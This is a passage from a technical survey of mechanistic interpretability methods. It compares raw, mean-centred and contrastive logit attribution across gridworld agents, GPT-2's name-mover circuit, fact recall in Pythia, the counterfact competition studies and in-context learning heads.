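A high correlation is also weaker support than it sounds. Write the logit for right as t + d/2 and the logit for left as t − d/2, where t is their average and d their difference. If t and d vary independently from state to state, the correlation between the two logits is

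(var(t) − var(d)/4) / (var(t) + var(d)/4)

With a standard deviation of 5 for t and 2 for d, this comes to 0.92. Yet a difference of 2 makes right more than seven times as likely as left. Because t includes the shared term, anything that raises and lowers all three logits together also increases the correlation without affecting any choice. A better check would measure the right-left difference directly, for the whole network and for each component.

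Three actions give only three pairs, so it is easy to report them all. Only two of the three contrasts are independent, because forward against left equals forward against right plus right against left. For the target-reward embedding, Bloom gives +1.13 for forward against right and −0.16 for right against left, so forward against left is +0.97, and the choice of rival to forward makes little difference. In general, n actions have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but n − 1 independent contrasts determine all of them.

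Another option is to select the runner-up again at every step. But when the runner-up switches from right to left, a component's score can jump even if its write stays the same, so a plot of scores over a whole game would have to mark which runner-up each score refers to.

Image classifiers raise the same problem with many more options. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) study maps of which parts of a picture support a class. They weight each rival class in proportion to its probability, as the log-odds scores in the toy example do, and reject both the runner-up contrast and the plain average. With head 0 ablated, the weights would be 0.54 for left and 0.46 for right.

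In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network gave a photograph a 0.73 probability of showing a northern fulmar and a 0.22 probability of showing a black-footed albatross. Blurring the areas that count against a class should make that class more likely. When they chose the areas with an ordinary map for the albatross, its probability fell to 0.01, because much of the blurred area supported both birds. When they used the weighted contrast to choose the areas, it rose to 0.84.

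*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the work, including a test on nine image classifiers. Small changes to the pixels in the direction given by the weighted contrast or the runner-up contrast raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. Changes based on the raw logit or the average contrast mainly raised the logit. The runner-up contrast therefore worked even with a thousand classes, but in pictures with three plausible classes, its maps for the top two were exact inverses of each other and contained no information about the third.

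### A larger agent

Bloom studied a harder task next, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023). The agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. The network, MemoryDT, has three layers with eight heads each, keeps its normalisation and chooses among seven actions. Since the only real decision is which way to turn, Bloom used the logit for left minus the logit for right. In one situation with a target of 0, this difference was −0.066, so the two turns were about equally likely. Swapping the key at the start for a ball changed the difference to −8.275, making right about 4,000 times as likely as left.

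Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, used the same difference to test whether they had found the network's representation of the object at the start. They identified a direction in the embeddings that separated keys from balls, and used it to predict where extra objects would mislead the agent. In most cases, adding two of these objects changed the logit difference by 80 to 90% as much as swapping the original object did. Both posts use the contrast to measure the result of an intervention, and neither splits it among components.

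The first MemoryDT post scores individual neurons by taking the dot product of each neuron's output vector with a single action's unembedding vector. Bloom found more high-scoring neurons in later layers for each of left, right and forward. These scores use no contrast, so they include the shared term.

The left-right contrast also omits five of MemoryDT's seven actions. This matters little on the agent's usual route, where the agent is confident of each move. But at a target of 0, once the agent is off that route, it gives some probability to actions such as "drop" and "done". A component that moved probability from both left and right to "done" could leave the left-right difference unchanged.

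## GPT-2 small choosing between two words

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers who want to study a single decision usually pick two words and build prompts around them. The best-known prompts look like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes them. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 blocks of 12 heads each.

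### Measuring the choice between two names

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference between the two names, here logit(Alice) − logit(Bob). It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them, but its average probability was only 49%.

These figures are compatible because the next word could be "them" or "the" as well as "Alice" or "Bob", and whatever favours names in general cancels out of the logit difference.

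On a similar prompt in the TransformerLens demo, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09, the runner-up "the" has 15.38, and "John" has 15.35. "Mary" leads "the" by 2.71 and "John" by 2.74, which is almost the same, but anything that favours names over articles adds only to its lead over "the".

The logit difference can miss changes in the probability of the correct word. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Bob once more, such as "Bob was tired," the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, but the probability of "Alice" rose from 0.49 to 0.59. Bob's probability was initially only about 0.014 (0.49 × e^−3.55), so nearly all of the gain must have come from words other than "Bob". When the extra sentence mentioned Alice instead, the difference fell to 1.23, and "Bob" had a higher logit than "Alice" on 23% of prompts.

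The logit difference between two names still includes any fixed preference for one of them. In GPT-2 small, the bias of the final normalisation raises "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt. The demo therefore runs each sentence twice, once with each name as the answer. For a sentence about Dan and Sid, the difference was 1.72 when the answer was "Dan" and 5.28 when it was "Sid". Averaging the two gives 3.50 and removes any fixed preference for "Sid".

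Researchers still use the measure with newer models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, which gets 99.9% of the name prompts right. Accuracy that high is not much use for comparing heads, but the logit difference, which averages 5.26, can still rise or fall. *For What Reason?* (2026) studies sentences that a model must complete with "able" or "unable", and scores each layer by its dot product with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors.

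### The heads that write the names

Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to find the heads that act directly on the output. They paired each prompt with a control that had three unrelated names, such as "Carol and Dave went to the store. Erin gave a drink to", and ran the model on both. They then ran the original prompt again with one head's write taken from the control run and every other head's write held fixed, and recorded the change in the logit difference. This change is close to the head's contribution on the original prompt minus its contribution on the control, but not identical, because the new write also affects the later MLP layers and the final normalisation.

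Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 increased it, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 decreased it (layers and heads are counted from zero).

Wang and colleagues call the three positive heads *name movers*. At the last position, these heads attend to "Alice" with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. The more a name mover attends to either name, the larger its raw contribution to that name (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and converted the result into logits. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

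The two *negative name movers* also attend to names, but what they write lowers the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. To test the circuit, they replaced the heads outside it with averages and then removed heads from within it. With 11.10 already removed, removing 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. With 9.9 already removed, removing 10.0 lowered it from 2.26 to 1.91, though this understates the name movers' effect because other heads partly take over when one is missing.

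Some heads would look different if we measured only their contributions to the logit for "Alice". Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and raise the logits for both "Alice" and "Bob", so they do little to decide between them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the opposite case in GPT-2 medium, where a negative head, 19.1, lowers the logit for the repeated name. An attribution of the logit for "Alice" alone would not include this effect.

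The name movers attend to Alice rather than Bob because of heads in earlier layers. *Duplicate-token heads* and *induction heads* detect, at the second "Bob", that the name has occurred before. The induction heads depend on *previous-token heads*, which copy information about each token to the next position. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, Bob) then move the result to the last position, where it makes the name movers attend less to Bob. The circuit has 26 heads, and most of them affect the answer mainly through other heads.

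### Why this word rather than that one

Explaining a choice by comparing it with an alternative is an older idea, which philosophers call contrastive explanation. Yin and Neubig applied it to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), some months before the study of the name task. They call the predicted word the target and the alternative the *foil*.

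Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods for scoring input words usually give the highest score to the last one, "from". That word explains why GPT-2 chose a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it chose "barking". The important word is "dog" when explaining why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying", and "stop" when explaining why it chose "barking" over "walking".

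Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. Two use the gradient of the target's logit with respect to each input word, and the third erases a word and measures how far the logit falls. The contrastive versions replace the target's logit with the difference between the target's and the foil's logits. For erasure, this is the same as subtracting the foil's score from the target's. The method that takes the size of the gradient must subtract the two gradients before measuring the size, so that large gradients pointing the same way cancel. Subtracting the two sizes would lose the directions.

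The main test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A simple rule picks out the earlier word that determines which sentence is correct, here "Katherine". On the largest GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked that word higher than the originals did, and the improvement tended to be larger when the word was further from the end. The originals did not always beat random scores. However, the test favours the contrastive versions, because the rule picks out whatever separates the target from the foil, and the originals don't use the foil.

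In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had found more likely.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points to overall accuracy, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. But with contrastive explanations, the students still did little better than chance when GPT-2 had made a mistake. They may also have overrated the explanations, since they found ordinary erasure useful 47% of the time and contrastive erasure useful 65% of the time, a much bigger difference than the one in accuracy.

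Yin and Neubig also grouped thousands of foils by which input words influenced the choice of the target over each foil. For the target "black", one group contained mostly colours, and another contained words such as "Asian", "English" and "American". A single explanation of why the model chose "black" would have mixed these two groups together.

### "Has" against "have"

Yin and Neubig's methods score the words of the prompt, not the parts of the network. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) connects the two. It splits each attention layer's contribution to a logit by source position, as in the decomposition of a head's write, and subtracts the corresponding contribution to the foil's logit.

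Their method, *ALTI-Logit*, also accounts for the vector at each position mixing in information from other words. It estimates what share of each vector comes from each input word and divides that vector's contribution to the logit accordingly. In their illustration, two vectors contribute 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. Adding up these contributions across all layers gives one score per input word. The shares are approximate because the method treats each layer's vectors as weighted averages of the previous layer's.

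The main example is "A report about the Impressionists", followed by "has" or "have". GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The verb has to agree with "report", although the plural "Impressionists" is closer. Ferrando and colleagues' table has one row per layer and colours each word by whether it pushes the difference towards "has" or "have". The final row, which gives the totals, shows that the model relies on "report". Contrastive versions of erasure and the two gradient methods failed to pick out "report", and their results differed from each other. Almost 98% of the probability went to other words, so the table explains the model's preference between "has" and "have" but not whether it predicted a verb at all.

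To evaluate the method, Ferrando and colleagues ranked the words of each prompt by score and averaged 1/rank for the word that determines which choice is correct. An average of 1 means that this word always ranked first. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 small. "Logit" is their method without the shares.

| Task | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
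| Name task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Verb agreement, subject about 4 tokens back | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb agreement, subject about 16 tokens back | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| "These children" or "these child" | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| "Hated by the teachers" or "hated by the pie" | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| "Even Danielle also" or "even Danielle ever" | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

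The shares help most when the deciding word is far away. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently align better with the linguistic evidence, but this is too strong for the last two rows, and in the last, both methods do worse than random. The perfect scores on the name task are also less impressive than they look, because the deciding word is the answer itself and any method that registers copying will find it. Every method in the comparison used a foil, so the results are evidence for ALTI-Logit but not for the contrast.

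Applying the decomposition to single heads supported the account of the name task. In a prompt with the names Angie and Yvette, Ferrando and colleagues found some heads that used the correct name to raise the logit difference and others that used it to lower the difference, as Wang and colleagues had found by intervening. Ferrando and colleagues also applied the contrast to neurons. One neuron favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another favours plurals after "these" or "those".

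### A raw logit of about −100

When a prompt has no obvious foil, using the raw logit of the predicted word can be badly misleading in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues report that the raw logit of the target word is around −100. The demo's 18.09 for "Mary" doesn't contradict this, because the demo subtracts the average unembedding vector when it loads the model, so its logits are already mean-centred.

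Suppose a word's raw logit is −100 and the average logit is −118, so the word is 18 above the average. The shared terms and the biases together account for the −118, and everything that distinguishes the word from the average accounts for the remaining 18. A component that raises the word's logit by 2 would then have a share of −2% of the raw logit.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared methods for scoring input words. One method, AttnLRP, passes a number back from the output to the input so that the words' scores add up to that number. The test used 300 sentences and GPT-2 small. It erased words one at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and tracked the probability of the predicted word. If the scores are good, the probability should fall faster when the high-scoring words are erased first. Random scores passed on 49% of sentences.

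AttnLRP passed on only 6% of the examples when starting from the raw logit. That is far below chance, so the scores contained information but ranked the words in roughly the wrong order. The scores had to add up to about −100, and their total was negative on 99.5% of the examples, so words that mattered a great deal tended to receive large negative scores. Starting from the mean-centred logit, AttnLRP passed on 99%, and Chen and colleagues' own method, UNPACK, passed on 100%.

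Direct logit attribution wouldn't reverse the ranking of components in this way, because it computes each contribution separately and doesn't require them to add up to a set total. But every score would still include the shared terms. For the name task, Chen and colleagues use the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors, which makes mean-centring unnecessary.

### Credit that appears on every prompt

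UNPACK traces credit further back than direct logit attribution. It starts with each component's direct contribution and assigns credit for it to the earlier components that influenced it, including those that affected where a head attended. It can also start from a particular head and rank the earlier components by the credit they receive. Chen and colleagues used this ranking to look for the connections in the name circuit.

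Among the heads that fed the name movers, the highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 4 when layer 0, the first block, was excluded, and 15 when it was included. Chen and colleagues suspected that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to every prompt whether or not the task is present. They tested this on 100 name prompts and 100 matched controls in which no name occurs twice, so the circuit has no duplicate to detect.

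| Credit from | To | Share on name prompts | Share on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | Name movers | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Layer-0 head 0.8 | Name movers | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | S-inhibition heads | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Layer-0 head 0.11 | S-inhibition heads | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | Induction heads | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Layer-0 head 0.9 | Induction heads | 8.3% | 10.0% |

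On the name prompts alone, head 0.8 looks nine times as important to the name movers as head 8.6. The controls show that head 0.8's share has little to do with the task, whereas head 8.6's share falls by more than half when the task is absent. The same pattern appears in layer 1, where head 1.8 supplies 6.2% of the S-inhibition heads' credit on name prompts and 7.7% on controls.

However, a head with a stable share may still matter. Head 0.1 is one of the duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues identified, yet its share of the S-inhibition heads' credit is higher on the controls (14.7%) than on the name prompts (10.8%). When they removed it from their circuit after already removing two other duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell from 1.90 to 0.60. The share measures only how much a head writes, and a head can write about the same amount on both kinds of prompt but write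 something different.

Comparing prompts is a different operation from comparing outputs. Let c be a component's write on the name prompt and c′ its write on the matched control, both after the final rescaling. Then

- the contrast between outputs is c · (u_Alice − u_Bob)
- the contrast between inputs is (c − c′) · u_Alice
- using both gives (c − c′) · (u_Alice − u_Bob)

Suppose a component raises all names by 2 on the name prompt and has no effect on them on the control prompt. The contrast between outputs removes it, but the contrast between inputs gives it a score of 2. If a component instead raises "Alice" by 1 relative to "Bob" on every prompt, it scores 1 on the contrast between outputs and is removed by the contrast between inputs. Path patching uses both contrasts, so neither kind of component would stand out in Wang and colleagues' results. The demo's average over swapped prompts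 also uses both. For Dan and Sid, logit(Dan) − logit(Sid) goes from 1.72 to −5.28 when the answer changes, and the average of 3.50 is half the size of that change.

The layer-0 credit in the table is for effects on other heads, not direct effects on the logits. A head has no list of output words from which we could choose a foil, so a better foil could not have exposed the problem.

Matched prompts can also change the interpretation of a score that already contrasts two outputs. Chen and colleagues asked whether the second "Bob" suppresses the prediction of "Bob", as the circuit implies. Measured against "Alice", the second "Bob" received 7.3% of the positive credit for "Bob", which on its own suggests that it mildly supports the prediction. But in a control prompt, an unrepeated name in the same position received 23.9% of the credit when the predicted word was that same name, and 8.7% when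 it was an unrelated name. Repetition had therefore removed all the credit that a name normally gets for being copied. In five Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention always received less credit than the first, and in three of them its credit was negative.

The results of such a comparison depend on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal the components that deal with the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, since those components do the same thing for both prompts. They also list several controls for the name task, each of which tests for something different. For example, swapping the names' positions does not test for the same thing as replacing the names.

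Wang and colleagues used such variations to find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and measured the same logit difference each time.

| Information about the repeated name | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 |
| Original position, random name | 2.45 |
| Other name's position, original name | −0.99 |
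| Other name's position, random name | −1.96 |
| Other name's position, other name | −3.16 |

The heads pass on both the position of the repeated name and the name itself, and the position matters more. The contrast between "Alice" and "Bob" was the same in every row, so only the changes to the prompt could separate the two kinds of information.

Suitable controls are not always available. Chen and colleagues also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They contrasted the average unembedding vector of the valid years with that of the invalid years, but had no matched prompts to test whether the layer-0 credit was specific to the task. Layer-0 components again held many of the top places in most rankings. Excluding them moved the components identified in earlier research from about tenth place into the top four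 in most cases. However, the assumption that layer-0 credit was only a bias came from the name task.

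## Language models recalling a fact

After mean-centring, a component's score still includes whatever the component adds equally to all the plausible answers. This is easy to see with prompts that ask for a fact, because their plausible answers all belong to one category, such as countries, and only one of them is right.

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 such prompts by hand, covering ten relations, such as the country a landmark is in, the sport a person plays and the company behind a product. A typical prompt is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Most of their results are for Pythia-2.8b, an open language model from 2023. They kept only prompts for which the right answer's logit was among the ten highest (it was usually the highest), and measured contributions to the answer's mean-centred logit.

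### Sorting heads by what they read

Chughtai and colleagues sorted the heads by splitting each head's contribution by source position. For each relation, they averaged how much of a head's contribution to the right answer came from the tokens that name the subject ("The Colosseum") and how much came from the tokens that express the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a *subject head* if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, a *relation head* if the ratio was more than ten the other way, and a *mixed head* otherwise. Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

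Subject heads raise the logits of words associated with the subject, whatever the question is. For the Colosseum, head 17.2 raises the logits of "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". When the question is which country Michael Jordan is from, at least one subject head still raises the logit of "basketball".

Relation heads raise words that suit the relation, whatever the subject. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the strongest relation head raised "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country" the most. "England" came fifth, "Netherlands" ninth and "France" eleventh. The MLP layers at the last position also raise many members of the right category.

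The sorting is imperfect because information about the subject can move to the relation tokens before a late head reads them. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by stopping the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" then fell from first to sixteenth among the words that mixed head 23.22 raised from the relation tokens. The correct country stayed first for the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal.

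In the larger Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 attends only to the relation tokens, yet it raises the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Blocking attention from the relation tokens to the subject removed this effect. The finding that the output of relation heads doesn't depend on the subject therefore applies to the smaller model and may not carry over to larger ones.

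### What all countries share

Let K be a category of plausible answers, m_K the average of their unembedding vectors, and m the average over the whole vocabulary, as before. A component's mean-centred contribution to answer a then splits into two parts:

c · (uₐ − m) = c · (uₐ − m_K) + c · (m_K − m)

The term c · (uₐ − m_K) measures how much more the component adds to the answer's logit than to the average logit in its category. The term c · (m_K − m) measures how much more it adds to the category's average logit than to the average logit over all words. The second term is the same for every country, so it cannot affect which country has the highest logit.

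On the Taj Mahal prompt, for example, head 23.22 contributes 1.11 to "India" and 0.91 to "Pakistan", a difference of only 0.20. The relation tokens supply 0.25 of the 1.11, but only about 0.025 of the 0.20.

The MLP layers are a more extreme case. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the words they raise most are "Niger", "Burk" (the start of "Burkina Faso") and "Georgia", and "France" is not in their top 50. For a range of relations, they raise the right answer less than other members of its category, so their contribution is negative when measured against those members. Yet they have the largest share of the right answer's mean-centred logit, at 30%, compared with 27% for mixed heads, 24% for relation heads and 18% for subject heads. The MLP layers and relation heads together account for 54%, though neither group favours the right answer within its category. These shares leave out several components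 with negative contributions.

### How partial answers add up

Chughtai and colleagues explain the role of these components with a toy network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and the logit for "no" is always 1.5. Neither part alone can recognise multiples of 6, but the logit for "yes" is higher than the logit for "no" exactly when both parts contribute.

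Recalling a country can work the same way. Suppose one subject head and one relation head make these contributions (the numbers are invented).

| Component | Italy | Spain | Rome | Average word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation head | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Italy ties with Rome when only the subject head is active, and with Spain when only the relation head is. With both heads active, Italy's logit is 3 higher than either rival's, which makes it about 20 times as likely as either. A contrast with Spain attributes this whole lead to the subject head, while a contrast with Rome attributes it to the relation head. Mean-centring assigns each head a contribution of 3.

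The logits of Pythia-2.8b follow this pattern. The three highest are for "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome" when the subject is the Colosseum, and for "France", "Belgium" and "Paris" when it is the Eiffel Tower.

To check that each group of components matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct effect on the logits and measured the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer. The table shows their average losses converted into probabilities.

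| Direct effect removed | Country of a landmark | Sport of a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% |
| Relation heads | 2% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 9% | 5% |
| MLP layers | 21% | 2% |

The relation heads matter a great deal here because the probability of the right answer depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. Without these heads, words that are not countries can become more probable than the right answer. In a second experiment, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the relation heads also help select the right member of the category, by replacing the outputs of the top five with those from a prompt about a different subject. For sports, performance did not change on average. For countries, the log-probability of the right answer did not fall on average, though the logit difference between the two subjects' answers shrank slightly. The relation heads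 are therefore essential for producing a country, but have little influence on which country it is.

### A false statement against a remembered fact

Researchers can also supply the rival in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat the false answer, "Google" (the *counterfact*), or recall the fact, "Apple". In tests on 10,000 prompts per model, GPT-2 small ranked the counterfact above the fact on 96% of prompts and Pythia-6.9B on about 70%.

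They attributed the difference logit(counterfact) − logit(fact) to layers and heads. The two words usually belong to the same category, such as companies, so most of what a component adds to the logits of every word in that category cancels out. In GPT-2 small, the first five layers contributed almost nothing to the difference, and attention layers generally contributed more than MLP layers. The name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 increased the difference, as did head 10.10. The negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 reduced it, and accounted for about 70% of all the negative contributions in the network.

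These two heads could produce the difference by raising the fact or by lowering the counterfact, so Ortu and colleagues looked at the two logits separately. The heads contributed −1.13 and −1.05 to the counterfact's logit, the lowest values in the network, and less than the average for their layers to the fact's logit. They favour the fact only because they suppress the counterfact more. The study's final logits are around 15, far from GPT-2's raw logits, so the scores appear to be mean-centred. If so, the heads lower the counterfact relative to the average word.

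Interventions supported the attribution. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the counterfact by five, the share rose to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

### What held up in replications

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study in 2025. In July, *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the original results held for both models. In GPT-2 small, the important heads favoured the same answer when other phrases, such as "Repeat" or "This is true", replaced "Redefine". Changing the attention of random heads in the same layers had no similar effect.

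Campregher and colleagues concluded that the heads suppress copying in general, which helps the model recall the fact only when the statement in the prompt is false. The researchers put the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and again increased the heads' attention to the stated answer. The share of right answers fell steadily as attention increased, whereas it should have fallen little if the heads suppressed only false statements. With ten times the usual attention, the share was below 70% in both models, and Pythia-6.9B often answered "the" or "also".

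The extra factual answers also didn't always require the model to remember anything. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With ten times the usual attention, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of these prompts but 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither answer. Far fewer of the Pythia-6.9B prompts were of this kind, and on the rest the intervention raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

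The other replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could recall. But without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the fact first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After filtering the prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues still found that the heads favouring the fact worked by suppressing the counterfact.

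Both groups found that wording had a large effect. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-2 small gave the fact, before and after increasing the two heads' attention fivefold.

| False statement | Request for the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iPhone was developed by Google" | "iPhone was developed by" | 4% | 50% |
| "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" | "iPhone was developed by" | 22% | 77% |
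| "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google" | "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by" | 0.1% | 30% |
| "iPhone was developed by Google" | "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" | 50% | 64% |

The last row comes from Dotsinski and colleagues, who used a smaller, filtered set of prompts. Their figure of 94% after the intervention excludes more than 1,300 prompts on which the model gave neither answer. Asking a question raised the share of factual answers about as much as changing the heads did in the original study, presumably because the model could no longer complete a repeated sentence.

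The results also varied by topic. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the intervention made the fact win more often than the counterfact only for prompts about vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. The first two topics made up more than half the prompts, and product names in them usually begin with the company's name.

Campregher and colleagues found that the contributions of individual heads depended more on the category of the answer than on that of the subject. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength but always favoured the same side. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the counterfact when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language. Its contribution to the logit difference averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Head 18.10 also switched sides and averaged 0.00. A ranking by average contribution would miss both heads, even though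 head 24.5 often has a large effect on single prompts.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, and found much less specialisation. Only one head stood out for favouring the counterfact. Turning it off raised factual answers from 15% to only 22%, and increasing the attention of the two heads that most favoured the fact gave the same result. They could not tell whether more heads contribute to the choice between fact and counterfact in this model or whether the attribution missed the important ones.

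### Two answers learned in training

In these prompts, the counterfact comes from the text and the fact from the model's weights. Pham and colleagues instead trained models on contradictory biographies, which put both answers in the weights. One biography of an invented person, Niels Cavalli, names a university beginning with "Uk", and another names one beginning with "Oh". A prompt that ends with "University of" makes the two compete. After training, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The split was similar in Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B.

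In the first version of the study, from January 2026, Pham and colleagues replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output from a prompt about someone whose biography gave only the desired answer. This made the desired answer rank first in at most about 22% of cases in GPT-2 XL, but in up to 70% in Qwen3-4B.

In a later version, Pham and colleagues calculated each head's contribution to each answer's logit separately, without taking the difference, and selected the 30 highest-scoring heads for each answer. They then dropped the heads that contributed strongly to both. Such a head may simply raise the logits of tokens that begin university names, in which case removing it would lower both answers' logits without distinguishing between them.

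With these heads dropped, setting the remaining heads' outputs to zero changed the model's answer far more often. The success rate rose by 41 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B, 52 in OPT-2.7B and 39 in Qwen3-4B. Dropping random heads instead worked less well. This is good evidence that a high score for one answer was a poor guide to which heads decided between the two answers.

Dropping whole heads is cruder than subtracting one contribution from the other, though. A head that contributes 3 to "Uk" and 2 to "Oh" favours "Uk" by 1, but this filter could discard it. The filter also did not improve results on conflicts about real-world facts from the DynamicQA dataset, and Pham and colleagues found no single circuit that handled conflicts in general.

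### Which rival to choose

For the Eiffel Tower, the runner-up to "France" is "Belgium". Comparing the two shows which components distinguish the tower's country from another country, and removes most of what relation heads and MLP layers add to all countries. Comparing "France" with "Paris" shows why the model names a country rather than a city. The choice of comparison can change the sign of a component's score. Head 26.8 contributes 1.90 to the mean-centred logit of "France" but 2.04 to that of "Paris", so its score against "Paris" is −0.14.

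Comparing "France" with a random word such as "table" mixes the two questions, much as mean-centring does. A counterfact in the prompt changes what the difference between "France" and "Belgium" measures. If the prompt already contains the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Belgium, the difference also reflects the heads that copy or suppress "Belgium".

The runner-up may not belong to the right category. Chughtai and colleagues checked alternative cities as completions of "England has the capital city of", and the highest-ranked, Kuala Lumpur, came 36th. Studying how a model selects a country requires comparing the answer with another country or with the average country.

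When the rival is a counterfact, the choice of rival can also change the model's answer. Ortu and colleagues sorted their prompts by how similar the fact and the counterfact were in meaning. Pythia-6.9B gave the fact on almost 45% of the prompts with the most similar pairs, compared with 30% overall.

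## Recent models choosing a label from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a classification task from its prompt alone. The prompt lists labelled sentences and ends with an unlabelled one, the *query*, which the model has to label. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model's weights never change. Such a task suits a contrast well, since the alternatives to the right label are the other labels in the prompt.

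### Heads that raise every label

The model has to work out which labels are possible and which of them fits the query. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for each step. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B on seven datasets with two to six labels each, and put eight examples in every prompt.

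They argue that the raw contribution to the right label is a poor guide to the heads that choose it, because a head may raise the wrong labels too. Their own score for a head with write c is

score = c · d / ‖c_L‖

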